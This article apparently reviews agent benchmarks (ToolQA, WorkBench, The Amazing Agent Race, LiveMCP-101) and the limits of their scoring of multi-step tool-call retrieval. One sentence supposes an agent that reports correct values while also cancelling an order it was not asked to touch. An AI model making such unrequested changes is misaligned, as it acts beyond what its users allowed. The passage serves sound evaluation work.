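# Measuring whether language-model agents retrieve the right results over long chains of tool calls

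## Tool chains, oracle scripts and what is scored

A language model connected to a company's order database, a flight search or a file store can request data, read what comes back and base its next request on it. Many useful tasks take several such requests in a row, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the task is to find something out, the score often fails to show whether the model found the right information, because a model can give the correct answer after retrieving the wrong records, or misreport the right ones.

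A model working in this way is an agent. Developers have largely settled on the definition in Willison's (2025) *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database lookup. The model cannot run it directly, so it writes a request containing the tool's name and its arguments, the inputs the tool needs. A surrounding program called the harness executes the request and returns the result to the model. One request with its result is a tool call. The loop continues until the model gives an answer, and the full record of messages, calls and results is the run's trajectory. In an evaluation, the harness also sets the task and scores the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an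 agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools hosted on servers. An example in its specification shows what makes a series of calls hard. The call that creates a shopping cart returns an identifier, which the model must include in every later call because the server does not track which cart each model is using. A hop is a step like this, where the agent needs a value from an earlier result to continue. A tool chain is a set of calls in which later ones use the results of earlier ones.

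### A chain of four calls

Suppose a shop's support agent receives a customer's email address and a request for five things: the customer's number, their newest order's number, that order's total, the warehouse that shipped it, and the warehouse's city. The intended route takes four tool calls.

1. Look up the email address. The result is customer 417.
2. List the orders of customer 417. The list includes orders 9048 and 9052 with their dates, and 9052 is the newest.
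3. Fetch order 9052. Its total is 84.50 and its warehouse is W3.
4. Look up warehouse W3. It is in Leeds.

The chain has three hops because the first call uses only the email address in the request and each later call depends on an earlier result. After the second call, the agent also has to compare dates to pick the newest order, because no tool returns it directly.

An oracle script is a program that makes these same calls and records the true values. Its author codes the steps, such as taking the customer number from the first result, passing it to the second tool, sorting the orders by date and keeping the latest. The script gets the numbers 417 and 9052 from the database when it runs, so they don't appear in the code. The five recorded values become the ground truth, against which a grader compares the agent's answer. Given a different email address, the same script produces a new task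 and five new answers with almost no extra work. Some evaluations instead use a reference plan, a written sequence of intended calls that a person, a program or another model follows to get the true values.

A few lines of code can supply the answers to a test that a capable model might fail, because the script's author has already done the difficult part by deciding which tools to use, in what order, and which field of each result matters. The agent has only a request in ordinary language and a list of tools, and must make those decisions itself.

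The comparison is fair only if the script interprets the request as a sensible reader would (for example, in deciding whether "newest" refers to the order date or the shipping date) and reads the same data as the agent. Either condition can fail. Live tools can return different values for the same call at different times, and audits have found published benchmarks with incorrect ground truth. A bug in a script is also worse than a human annotator's mistake in one respect, because it corrupts every task the script generates.

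*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early large-scale demonstration of the method. It has 1,530 questions about eight collections of data, including flight records, coffee prices and Airbnb listings, and gives models 13 tools for searching the data and calculating with the results. ChatGPT proposed most of the question templates, and people selected the usable ones. One template asks whether the flight from a given origin to a given destination on a given date was cancelled or diverted. A program filled the blanks with values from the data. The researchers then used the same values as arguments in a matching chain of operations (load the flight table, filter it to the right row, read off the value) and stored the output as the correct answer. The grader put the model's answer and the stored answer into a uniform format and required an exact match, regardless of which tools the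 model had used.

The scores are now dated. In 2023, the best system on the easy questions answered 43.1% of them correctly, and a different system did best on the hard ones, with 8.2%. The hard questions mostly required averages, counts or comparisons over many records. The error analysis is less dated. Nearly half of the errors made by the system that did best on hard questions came from passing wrong arguments to tools, its most common failure. In any test of retrieval, a model may simply remember the answer, so Zhuang and colleagues chose recent, obscure or invented data. ChatGPT without tools answered only 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones. Recent data loses this protection once newer models have trained on it, but invented records, like those of customer 417, keep it as long as the benchmark itself stays out of the training data.

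### Scoring the reported values

Suppose the agent finds customer 417 and lists the orders, but makes one mistake and picks order 9048. That order totals 61.20, and it also shipped from W3 in Leeds.

| Required value | Oracle script | Agent | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 417 | 417 | yes |
| Newest order | 9052 | 9048 | no |
| Total | 84.50 | 61.20 | no |
| Warehouse | W3 | W3 | yes |
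| City | Leeds | Leeds | yes |

Let *n* be the number of required values, *r* the number of them for which the agent reported anything, and *c* the number it reported correctly. Then:

- field accuracy = *c* / *n*
- precision over reported values = *c* / *r*
- exact match = 1 if *c* = *n*, and 0 otherwise

In this run, *n* and *r* are both 5 and *c* is 3. Field accuracy and precision are both 3/5, and exact match is 0.

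Precision differs from field accuracy only when the agent leaves something out. If the agent had been unsure which order was newest and had left the order number and total blank, its field accuracy would still be 3/5, but its precision would be 3/3. That is a much better result for a user, who would notice a blank but not a wrong total. But precision alone is easy to exploit, because an agent that reports only the customer number also gets 1. If the agent reports no values, precision is undefined, so the benchmark needs a convention for that case.

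Averages over many tasks can also hide how errors are distributed. For example, two agents might each attempt 100 tasks with five required values per task. The first gets exactly one value wrong on every task, so its mean field accuracy is 0.8 and its mean exact match is 0. The second gets everything right on 80 tasks and nothing right on the other 20, so its mean field accuracy is also 0.8, but its mean exact match is 0.8. Only the second agent would be useful to someone who needs complete records.

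Even 3/5 arguably overstates how well the shop agent did. It read "W3" from the record of the wrong order and then got "Leeds" from "W3". Both values are correct only because the customer's two orders happened to ship from the same warehouse. If order 9048 had shipped from a different warehouse in another city, the same mistake would have reduced field accuracy to 1/5. Field accuracy counts correct values, which is different from counting correct steps when the values depend on one another.

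All three measures also need a rule for when two values are equal, so that an agent does not fail for writing 84.5 instead of 84.50. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents that use websites, takes a typical approach. Its grader first standardizes character encoding and numeral format, then accepts an answer if it contains an expected value and none of a list of excluded alternatives. Without the exclusion list, an agent could get credit for an answer that gives both the right value and a wrong one.

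### Four things a grader can compare

Field accuracy and exact match apply to the set of reported values. A benchmark can instead grade only the final answer, the outputs of individual calls, or the state of the database when the run ends, and the same run gets very different scores depending on what is graded.

| What the grader compares | In the shop example | Result for the run that picked order 9048 |
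|---|---|---|
| The final answer | The city | Pass |
| The set of reported values | Five values | Field accuracy 3/5, exact match 0 |
| The outputs of individual calls | Four results | 3 of 4 match |
| The final state of the database | No change expected | Pass |

Grading only the final answer is easy and leaves the agent free to take any route. If the request had been only for the city, "Leeds" would be true and a grader would be right to accept it, but it would be poor evidence that the agent can find a customer's newest order. The evidence is weaker when fewer different answers are possible. If the shop used four warehouses in four cities equally often, an order picked at random would give the right city about one time in four. It would almost never give the right total, so a correct total is much stronger evidence that the agent found the right order.

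**The set of reported values.** Asking the agent for the intermediate values as well as the final answer exposes the mistake and gives some idea of where it happened. If the customer is right but the order is wrong, the agent made its mistake between those two steps. The agent must report the values in a form that a program can compare. Many benchmarks grade prose answers with an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, but the judge introduces errors of its own.

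To score **the outputs of individual calls**, the grader looks for the oracle script's results in the agent's trajectory. The share it finds is the output match, which is 3/4 in the example because only the fetched order record differs. This measures what the agent retrieved, which may differ from what it told the user. An agent could fetch order 9052, score 4/4, and then copy the total wrongly into its answer.

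Many earlier benchmarks compared the calls themselves rather than their outputs. Some of the measures collected in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) check whether the agent chose the right tool and named the right parameters. The shop agent would score perfectly on both, because a request for order 9048 is well formed and goes to the correct tool. The survey notes that checks on a call's syntax can likewise miss a wrong or invented value, and it describes running the calls as the more thorough test. Requiring one particular sequence of calls has the opposite problem. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) observes that this penalises agents that reach the goal by an equally good route.

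A grader can check the final state of the database, which suits tasks in which the agent is supposed to change something. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database, not on the agent saying that the flight is booked. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) were early advocates of this method in *WorkBench*. They built a simulated office with five databases and 26 tools, and wrote 690 tasks, such as cancelling the next meeting with a named colleague. Each task template came with a kind of oracle script for actions, a function that computed the correct changes to the databases. A run passed if the databases ended up as the function specified, whatever calls the agent had made. In one run, the agent tried to create a task on a board called "Front End", received an error explaining that the board was called "Front end", and tried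 again successfully. The WorkBench grader passed this run, though a grader that matched call sequences could have failed it for the extra call.

### Why retrieval needs its own measurements

A check on the final state cannot measure retrieval because reading data does not change the database. In the shop example, the correct run, the run with the wrong order and a run with no calls all end in the same state.

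This has affected scores on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It grades the final database and, in some tasks, whether the reply contains a required piece of text. When the agent should refuse a refund, for example, the database should stay unchanged and there may be no required text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that the released scorer accepted an empty run on 5 of 115 retail tasks. In tasks where the agent should refuse, it is supposed to look up the booking first, but the grade is the same whether or not it does.

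Some newer graders ignore calls that only read data, by design. The one in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) extracts only the successful calls that changed something and replays those changes on a copy of the starting state. That is sensible because its purpose is to catch agents making unauthorised changes.

Tasks that change something also depend on retrieval, but they test it only indirectly. Asked to cancel the next meeting with a colleague called Nadia, an agent tested by Styles and colleagues deleted event 196 instead of event 35. This is much the same error as picking order 9048, and it came to light only because a deletion followed. The WorkBench paper acknowledges that it does not assess tasks consisting purely of retrieval, and points to ToolQA as a possible model for doing so. What follows therefore concentrates on the information that agents retrieve and report. Pysklo and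 colleagues identify a limitation of this approach, which is that comparing returned values cannot show whether the agent also altered something. For example, an agent could report all five values correctly but also cancel order 9048.

### Other meanings of "oracle"

Benchmark papers use the word "oracle" in ways that have little to do with a script that produces answers.

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. In this sense, the grader is the oracle, and the script only supplies it with data. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses the word this way for its replaying grader.

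In their survey, Barr and colleagues also define two terms that apply to the graders above. A test oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is truly correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is truly correct. Correctness here is judged by an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, which they call the ground truth (a broader use of the phrase than a list of true values). Suppose a correct run is one that reports all five values correctly. The grader that checks only the city is then complete, because every correct run ends in Leeds, but unsound, because it also accepts the run with order 9048. A grader that requires the script's exact sequence of calls is incomplete, because it rejects correct runs that used a different sequence. Test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so a benchmark's designers usually have to decide which kind of error they prefer.

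Some studies also use *oracle agents*. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, the oracle agent has far more background material than the agents under test. It proposes a list of steps for each task, carries them out on a freshly reset system and records each output, and a human reviewer checks the result. This is close to an oracle script written by a model. The oracle agent in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instead tests whether a task is solvable and produces no ground truth of its own. It receives the expected changes and the list of expected tools in advance, and if it still cannot complete a scenario, the designers correct or remove that scenario.

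*Oracle mode*, finally, limits which tools the agent may use. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran models in three settings. In oracle mode, the model received only the minimal set of tools that a task's annotators considered necessary. In standard mode it received more than 220 tools, and in the largest setting more than 550. In the shop task, an agent in oracle mode would have only the four lookup tools, but it would not be told that 9052 is the newest order, so it could still pick 9048.

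Oracle mode also does not set a ceiling on performance. One version of Qwen3-235B scored 44.8% in oracle mode and 53.2% in standard mode, which provides more tools. Lei and colleagues suggest that the additional tools made possible solutions that the annotators had not thought of. Most models did worse with more tools; DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 46.8% to 32.2%. The benchmark also contains oracle scripts in the sense used for the shop example, though not under that name. For questions whose answers change with time, such as those about flight schedules, a script fetches the current answer and the grader compares the model's answer with it.

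## The Amazing Agent Race: branching chains with one computed answer

The four calls in the shop example form a straight line, but other tasks branch. To compare two couriers' delivery times for order 9052, an agent has to look up each courier separately and then use both results. A dependency graph shows this structure, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. The arrows never form a loop, because a step cannot depend on its own result, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), agents working on branching tasks often fail because they construct the wrong graph, not because they choose the wrong tool.

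*The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long chains of tool calls with 1,400 puzzles, 800 of them linear and 600 branching. For each puzzle, the agent gets the address of a Wikipedia page, a riddle and 19 tools. It has to follow the clues to other pages, call services such as Google Maps or a stock-price database, do arithmetic on what it finds, and answer with a digit from 0 to 9.

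The paper criticizes earlier benchmarks because most of their tasks are short and linear. Of the six it checked, ToolBench, ToolHop and GAIA contained only simple chains, as did 94% of tasks in TaskBench, 62% in T-Eval and 55% in NESTFUL. Average length ranged from about two steps to five. The paper gives an average of 22.1 stops for its own puzzles, but this covers only the branching ones. The linear ones average 15.0, and the whole set averages about 18. The project's web page, Minnesota NLP's *The Amazing Agent Race*, similarly ignores the 800 linear puzzles when it describes the benchmark as 0% linear. Many stops also need no tool chain, because the agent only reads a page or does a sum. The web page lists an average of 4.0 tools for a linear puzzle and 12.0 for a branching one.

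### How a program makes a puzzle

Generation takes eight steps.

1. *Crawl.* Starting from a Wikipedia article, the program collects pages up to three links away.
2. *Plan.* GPT-4o, a language model, plans a route through them.
3. *Build.* The program turns the route into stops. At some, the agent must read a fact from a page. At others, called roadblocks, it must run a short tool chain from one of 17 templates, such as finding a place's coordinates and then its elevation. At detours it transforms an earlier value, for example by taking the next prime number.
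4. *Validate.* The program tries the tool chains on the live services.
5. *Link.* It joins the stops together.
6. *Augment.* In branching puzzles, it inserts forks and merges.
7. *Execute.* A "golden executor" runs every stop in dependency order, so that each one has its inputs before it starts. It stores all the intermediate values and computes the final digit.
8. *Verbalize.* GPT-4o writes the riddle that the agent will see.

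The golden executor is an oracle script that works from the plan rather than the riddle, so its success proves only that the tools can produce the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore also check that the finished riddle implies the answer unambiguously. Such checks are worth having because many hard tasks turn out to be flawed. When Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the reviewers rejected roughly a third as broken.

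The Amazing Agent Race calls the fork-and-merge pattern a diamond. In its example, one stop identifies a place, one branch finds its elevation, the other counts points of interest nearby, and a merge stop combines the two numbers. Suppose the elevation is 39 metres, the count is 12 and the merge adds them to get 51. The executor can run the two branches in either order, but the merge has to wait for both. If an agent misreads the clue and picks the wrong place, both numbers will probably be wrong. If it gets only the elevation lookup wrong, the count is still right but the sum is wrong. Each diamond adds three stops. Easy branching puzzles have one diamond, and those at the hardest level, "extreme", have three to five.

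### Three scores and what they locate

Kim and colleagues score each run in three ways:

- finish-line accuracy is 1 if the digit is correct and 0 otherwise
- pit-stop visit rate = required Wikipedia pages visited / required pages
- roadblock completion rate = required tool chains completed / required tool chains

Together, these measures show roughly where the agent failed. The Amazing Agent Race classifies a wrong digit as a navigation error if the agent visited fewer than half of the required pages, and as a tool-use error if it visited at least half but completed fewer than half of the tool chains. If the agent reached at least half on both, the paper classifies the failure as a computation error, assuming that the agent had what it needed and combined it wrongly.

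Neither rate checks the values that the agent obtained. In one extreme puzzle with 36 stops, an agent visited 1 of the 14 required pages but still got a perfect roadblock completion rate, because it had called every expected type of tool, though with inputs from the wrong pages. The visit rate can instead penalize an agent that found the right value, for example by reading a page's elevation figure in a search result without opening the page. Graders that require one sequence of calls are open to the same objection.

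The benchmark stores the executor's intermediate values, and the share an agent gets right is close to field accuracy. In 20.5% of one agent's linear runs, the agent got at least 80% of these values right but the final digit wrong. Exact match on the final digit scores these runs zero, the same as a run that found nothing.

### Results by agent and difficulty

The main tests used three harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the much simpler mini-swe-agent. The figures below are percentages, with linear puzzles first and branching ones second.

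| Agent and model | Correct digit | Correct, all 1,400 | Pages visited | Tool chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 / 35.8 | 36.6 | 52.9 / 38.7 | 64.3 / 71.6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 37.1 / 31.7 | 34.8 | 60.3 / 43.0 | 65.7 / 68.0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 / 30.7 | 32.1 | 55.9 / 37.5 | 54.5 / 56.3 |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4 | 31.2 / 29.5 | 30.5 | 58.4 / 42.1 | 50.5 / 48.5 |
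| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4-mini | 26.1 / 28.7 | 27.2 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 34.4 / 32.6 |

The best accuracy over all 1,400 puzzles is 36.6%, as stated on the project page and in one of the paper's figure captions. The paper's abstract gives 37.2% for the full set, but that is the best score on the 800 linear puzzles. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and neither the project page nor Harbor, the evaluation framework that hosts the puzzles, lists results for the newer ones.

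On linear puzzles, accuracy falls as difficulty rises. Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 solved 45.0% of the easy puzzles and 31.5% of the extreme ones. From easy to extreme, its visit rate fell from 88.7% to 37.1%, and its completion rate fell from 82.8% to 49.2%.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the harness matters as much as the size of the model. On linear puzzles, replacing mini-swe-agent with Codex CLI raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.9 points, and replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4 inside Codex CLI added 4.0. But the second figure compares GPT-5.4 only with its smaller version, so I trust a broader comparison by Shi and colleagues more. They ran eight models of widely varying ability on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses, and found that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses.

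### What a single digit can hide

With ten possible answers, a run that went wrong can still end on the right digit. Let *s* be the share of puzzles that an agent really solves, and suppose it guesses uniformly on the rest. Then:

- observed accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/10
- *s* = (observed accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9

An observed 37.2% corresponds to about 30.2% solved. The other 7 points are luck, which is nearly one pass in five.

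The estimate assumes that agents always answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model run in Codex CLI on the linear puzzles, scored 3.1%. The paper calls this "barely above" the 10% random baseline, but it is well below it. The model answered in only about 5% of its runs, mostly because it was still reasoning when the ten-minute limit expired. Roughly three in five of its answers were correct, so the score reflects the time limit more than the model's ability to follow a chain.

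Reducing the answer to a single digit exposes small changes in what the live tools return, although Kim and colleagues argue that it absorbs them. The last step reduces a number either to its final digit (the remainder after division by 10) or to its digital root, which comes from adding the digits repeatedly until one is left. If the elevation in the diamond example changes from 39 to 40, the sum goes from 51 to 52, the final digit from 1 to 2 and the digital root from 6 to 7. A whole-number change in the sum leaves the final digit the same only if it is a multiple of 10, and the digital root only if it is a multiple of 9. Earlier steps sometimes hide a change before it reaches this reduction (the next prime after both 24 and 25 is 29). Accepting any answer within, say, 2% of the true sum would give the intended protection.

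The Amazing Agent Race also stores the executor's values as a safeguard, which keeps the grading consistent, but the agent's own calls may still return newer data. The paper treats 15 of the 17 tool templates as stable over time, including the one that counts nearby places. That template appears in 506 of the 800 linear puzzles, and its counts can change as cafés and shops open and close. If a count has gone from 12 to 13 since the executor ran, an agent that does everything correctly fails. LiveMCP-101 deals with this by rerunning its reference plan alongside the agent.

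The effect of drift on these scores is unknown, but it can be substantial when ground truth comes from changing data. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) computes its answers by running code on values from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Human reviewers judged 76% of the resulting questions and answers valid, and outdated entries accounted for 35% of the errors.

### Right answers without the required pages

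On branching puzzles, accuracy *rises* with difficulty for all five agents, even as they visit fewer of the required pages. The strongest and weakest of the GPT agents show the pattern clearly (all figures are percentages):

| Branching puzzles | GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI: pages visited | Correct digit | GPT-5.4-mini in mini-swe-agent: pages visited | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.1 | 26.0 | 63.6 | 24.0 |
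| Medium | 55.5 | 30.0 | 42.6 | 28.0 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 25.9 |
| Extreme | 24.3 | 35.9 | 21.7 | 34.2 |

On the extreme puzzles, the weaker agent completed only 20.7% of the tool chains and the stronger one completed 55.3%, yet the weaker agent scored within two points of the stronger one.

Part of the explanation is what Kim and colleagues call shortcuts, which are correct answers from runs that visited under 30% of the required pages. These make up 14 to 21% of all runs on branching puzzles, and 88% of the correct answers on extreme ones. Without them, accuracy on branching puzzles would fall from about 31% to between 14 and 17%. Kim and colleagues argue that agents mostly do real work to reach these answers. About 62% of the intermediate values in branching puzzles come from tools or arithmetic, and the riddle often contains enough information for an agent to call the right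 tool directly, for instance to look up the coordinates of a place mentioned in a clue. In shortcut runs, agents got 60.9% of the intermediate values right.

Uniform guessing cannot account for most of the shortcuts either. Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini gave a wrong answer after visiting under half of the pages in 47.3% of its branching runs. If all its runs with so few visits had ended in guesses, about one would have passed for every nine that failed. Those lucky passes would make up about 5% of runs, while shortcuts make up at least 14%.

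That still doesn't explain why such different agents score almost the same. Some digits may be much more common than others among the correct answers, so that botched calculations often produce them. The paper's random baseline picks all ten digits equally often and would not reveal this. Always giving the most common digit would be a better baseline. Whatever the cause, a correct digit on an extreme branching puzzle is weak evidence that the agent retrieved the intended information.

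### Is finding inputs harder than using tools?

The paper's main conclusion is that agents use tools well but navigate badly. Its abstract reports navigation errors in 27 to 52% of trials and tool-use errors in fewer than 17%. These ranges cannot cover every difficulty level, because the breakdown for Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini reaches 59.2% navigation errors on extreme branching puzzles. Overall, that agent's runs divide as follows:

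| Puzzles | Navigation error | Tool-use error | Computation error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.9% | 8.6% | 27.4% | 33.1% |
| Branching | 47.3% | 3.8% | 18.2% | 30.7% |

On linear puzzles, computation errors are nearly as common as navigation errors, and on the easy ones they are eight times as common (40% against 5%). The number of tool-use errors is low partly because The Amazing Agent Race checks navigation first, so a run that fails at both navigation and tool use counts only as a navigation error. Among the failed runs that passed the navigation check, 24% on linear puzzles and 17% on branching ones had tool-use errors. Because the completion rate ignores whether a tool received the right input, some of the "computation" errors may also be tool calls with wrong arguments.

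The agents' searches are better evidence for the conclusion. Failed runs ended up on the wrong pages despite making 56% more web searches and fetching 18% more pages than successful runs with the same model and harness. Over 98% of tool calls were well formed in both groups. *LLM-WikiRace*, which tests only whether a model can get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, also finds that newer models have difficulty navigating. The best of them, Gemini 3.1, succeeded in 29% of the hard games.

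The effect of branching itself is harder to isolate. Visit rates were 14 to 18 points lower on branching puzzles than on linear ones (the paper's text says 13 to 18), while completion rates changed little or rose. Kim and colleagues infer that forks and merges do not confuse agents that reach the right pages, and that the added difficulty comes entirely from longer trails. However, when Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 scored at least 80% on both rates, it gave the right digit in 50.3% of linear puzzles but only 31.7% of branching ones, which they attribute to the difficulty of combining values through merges. The 31.7% figure is based on only 60 puzzles. The branching puzzles are also longer and use three times as many tools, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of shape from that of length, which controlled tests such as FuncBenchGen vary on purpose. *FDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis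 agents, has a similar problem. Features such as forks and long dependency chains tracked performance better than the official difficulty levels did, but they tended to occur together with harder database queries.

DRBENCHER divides the task into finer steps than the Amazing Agent Race does. Its questions describe a subject, such as a mountain, without naming it, and ask for a calculation from its properties, such as the air pressure at the summit. The strongest model that Lee and colleagues tested identified the right subject 86% of the time but answered only 20% of the questions correctly, and the main obstacle was retrieving the properties. In the Amazing Agent Race, an agent that opened the right page but took the wrong elevation from it would still get full credit for the visit.

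## LiveMCP-101: rerunning the reference plan on live data

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that asks for the titles and links of the five most recently opened unresolved issues, such as bug reports, in the public repository of the Kubernetes software project. An answer stored in advance would become wrong as soon as someone opened a new issue or closed one of the five.

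Drift is a change in what a live tool returns for the same call. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses live MCP servers, measured drift by repeating 246 recorded reference runs. Of the calls that completed, 67% returned something different from the original recording. Outright breakage, such as a changed tool interface, accounted for only 0.4%. Developer tools returned identical results 90% of the time, compared with 19 to 25% for search-ranked scholarly and government sources.

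A different output does not always change the answer. A new comment on a web page, for example, makes no difference if the task only needs the page's title. But the longer the chain, the more likely it is that a changed result will affect the answer. If each call independently had a 90% chance of returning the same result as before, all five calls in a chain would do so only 59% of the time.

### Storing a plan instead of an answer

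Yin and colleagues store a reference plan for each task and rerun it whenever they test an agent. For the Kubernetes task, the plan is to search for the five newest open issues, then write their titles and links to a file. A reference agent follows this plan while the agent under test works from the request alone, and an LLM judge compares the two results. Because both agents search live data during the test, an issue opened the night before should appear in both lists.

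Suppose people open ten issues a day at random times. A list stored a day earlier would almost certainly be out of date. If the two agents search two minutes apart, the chance that a new issue appears in between is about 1.4%.

The benchmark has 101 tasks (30 easy, 30 medium and 41 hard) and draws on 260 tools from 41 MCP servers. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the requests, and people revised them over several rounds, discarding unrealistic ones. o3 also drafted the plans, which specify the tools, their arguments and Python code for extracting values from the results. The researchers ran the drafts and corrected mistakes in logic, tool choice, arguments and data processing, which took about 120 hours of expert work. They then checked every task in at least three runs. The finished plans average 5.4 tool calls, and the longest has 15.

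The agent under test can take any route to the answer. It has access to 15 servers with 76 to 125 tools, many of them irrelevant to the task, and can work for up to 30 rounds, each with one or more calls.

### Scores from 1 to 5

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges the result on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the agent's output conveys the same information as the reference, a 4 allows small omissions or inaccuracies, a 3 means that about half is correct, and a 1 means that nothing is. For a result with score *s*:

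- normalized score = (*s* − 1) / 4
- success = 1 if the normalized score is 1.00, and 0 otherwise

The success rate is the share of tasks with a score of 5, and the average result score is the mean of the normalized scores. They resemble exact match and field accuracy, except that a model estimates how much is correct instead of a program counting it. The shop agent that reported three of five values correctly would probably get a 3, which normalizes to 0.5 and does not count as a success. The judge also scores the trajectory from 1 to 5, but this doesn't affect the success rate.

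A pass on the Kubernetes task is much better evidence of retrieval than a correct digit in the Amazing Agent Race, because an agent is very unlikely to guess five current titles and links.

Yin and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now historical. These are some of them, in percent:

| Model | Success, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average result score |
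|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.4 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 39.0 | 73.0 |
| o3 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 41.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 29.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 4.9 | 42.6 |

With only 101 tasks, the 95% margin of error for GPT-5's overall score is roughly 10 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The drop from easy to hard tasks is much larger, but it does not isolate the effect of chain length, because the researchers assigned difficulty levels by judging both the length of the chain and the complexity of the reasoning.

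### Seven ways to fail

The paper sorts failures into seven types:

- ignoring a requirement in the request
- answering from the model's own knowledge instead of calling the necessary tool
- planning at length without acting
- choosing the wrong tool
- passing malformed arguments
- passing well-formed arguments with the wrong content
- misreading or miscopying a correct result

The most common problem was tool calls with well-formed arguments but the wrong content. These caused failures on 16 to 25% of all tasks for the best models and on more than 40% for some weaker ones. In one task, a user's wife works at a basketball arena, and the user gives riddles describing three stores where she shops. One store belongs to a chain whose name is also on an arena. The answer is Target, but the agent chose Chase, assumed that she worked at the Chase Center in San Francisco, and searched for the nearest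 Chase Bank. The tools accepted its calls and returned real places.

Malformed arguments were negligible for the strongest models but caused failures on 48% of Llama 3.3 70B's tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest that Llama had little training on MCP, which spread after the model's release.

### How far to trust the judge

Human experts checked the judge by scoring 30 tasks for each of six models without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, exceeded 0.85 for results and 0.78 for trajectories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

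However, the quadratic weighting treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as one-sixteenth as serious as one between 1 and 5. The success rate counts only a 5 as a pass, so the judge could wrongly pass or fail a fair number of cases and kappa could still be high. The share of cases in which the experts and the judge agreed on whether the score was 5 would be more informative.

GPT-4.1 is both the judge and one of the models under test, so it might favor its own answers. A second check found no sign of this. GPT-4.1's success rate stayed at 35.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced it as judge, and rose to 37.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. For each of the six models in this check, the success rates under the three judges were within two percentage points of one another.

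Complete reruns were fairly stable too, with no model's success rate varying by more than 3.4 points over three runs. However, the scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that these runs used 60 tasks instead of 101. A judge that also writes its own criteria can be much less stable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), for example, recorded scores from 57.9% to 76.8% in 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a separate benchmark.

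### When the reference is wrong

All three judges compared the agent's answer with the same kind of reference, so their agreement does not show that the reference is right. One of the plans printed in the paper appears to be wrong. The task is to find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools" and give each video's views per minute of running time, but the plan is to search for "AI art generator tutorial". If the evaluation used this plan, the reference would probably contain different videos, and an agent that followed the request exactly would fail. Rerunning the plan to get current data would not correct the error, because it would repeat the same search.

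A plan can also be too narrow. One hard task asks for *all* Airbnb listings within a certain price range and a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena in Toronto. The plan's Airbnb step is a single search for "downtown Toronto" that requests only the first page of results. An agent that used the arena's name in its search, or requested a second page, might find suitable listings that are missing from the reference, and the judge could then mark it down for including them.

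The reference agent that executes the plan is GPT-4.1, not a script. Yin and colleagues chose it for its speed and its ability to follow instructions. The plan specifies which tools to call and in what order, but GPT-4.1 still has to insert values from earlier results into later calls and write the final output. It can make mistakes in both, even when the plan is correct.

Such mistakes would become more common in longer plans. If GPT-4.1 carried out each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 95% of five-step plans without a mistake but only 86% of fifteen-step plans. A perfect agent would then appear to do worse on longer chains. The real error rate may be much lower, but hard tasks would still be affected most. When GPT-4.1 is the model being tested, it might also make the same mistake as it did when running the reference plan, and the judge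 would receive two matching answers.

An oracle script would avoid execution errors. For the Kubernetes task, a few lines of code could run the search and copy the titles and links. If the plan contained the wrong search phrase, the script would still produce the wrong results, but the error would be the same each time and so easier to find.

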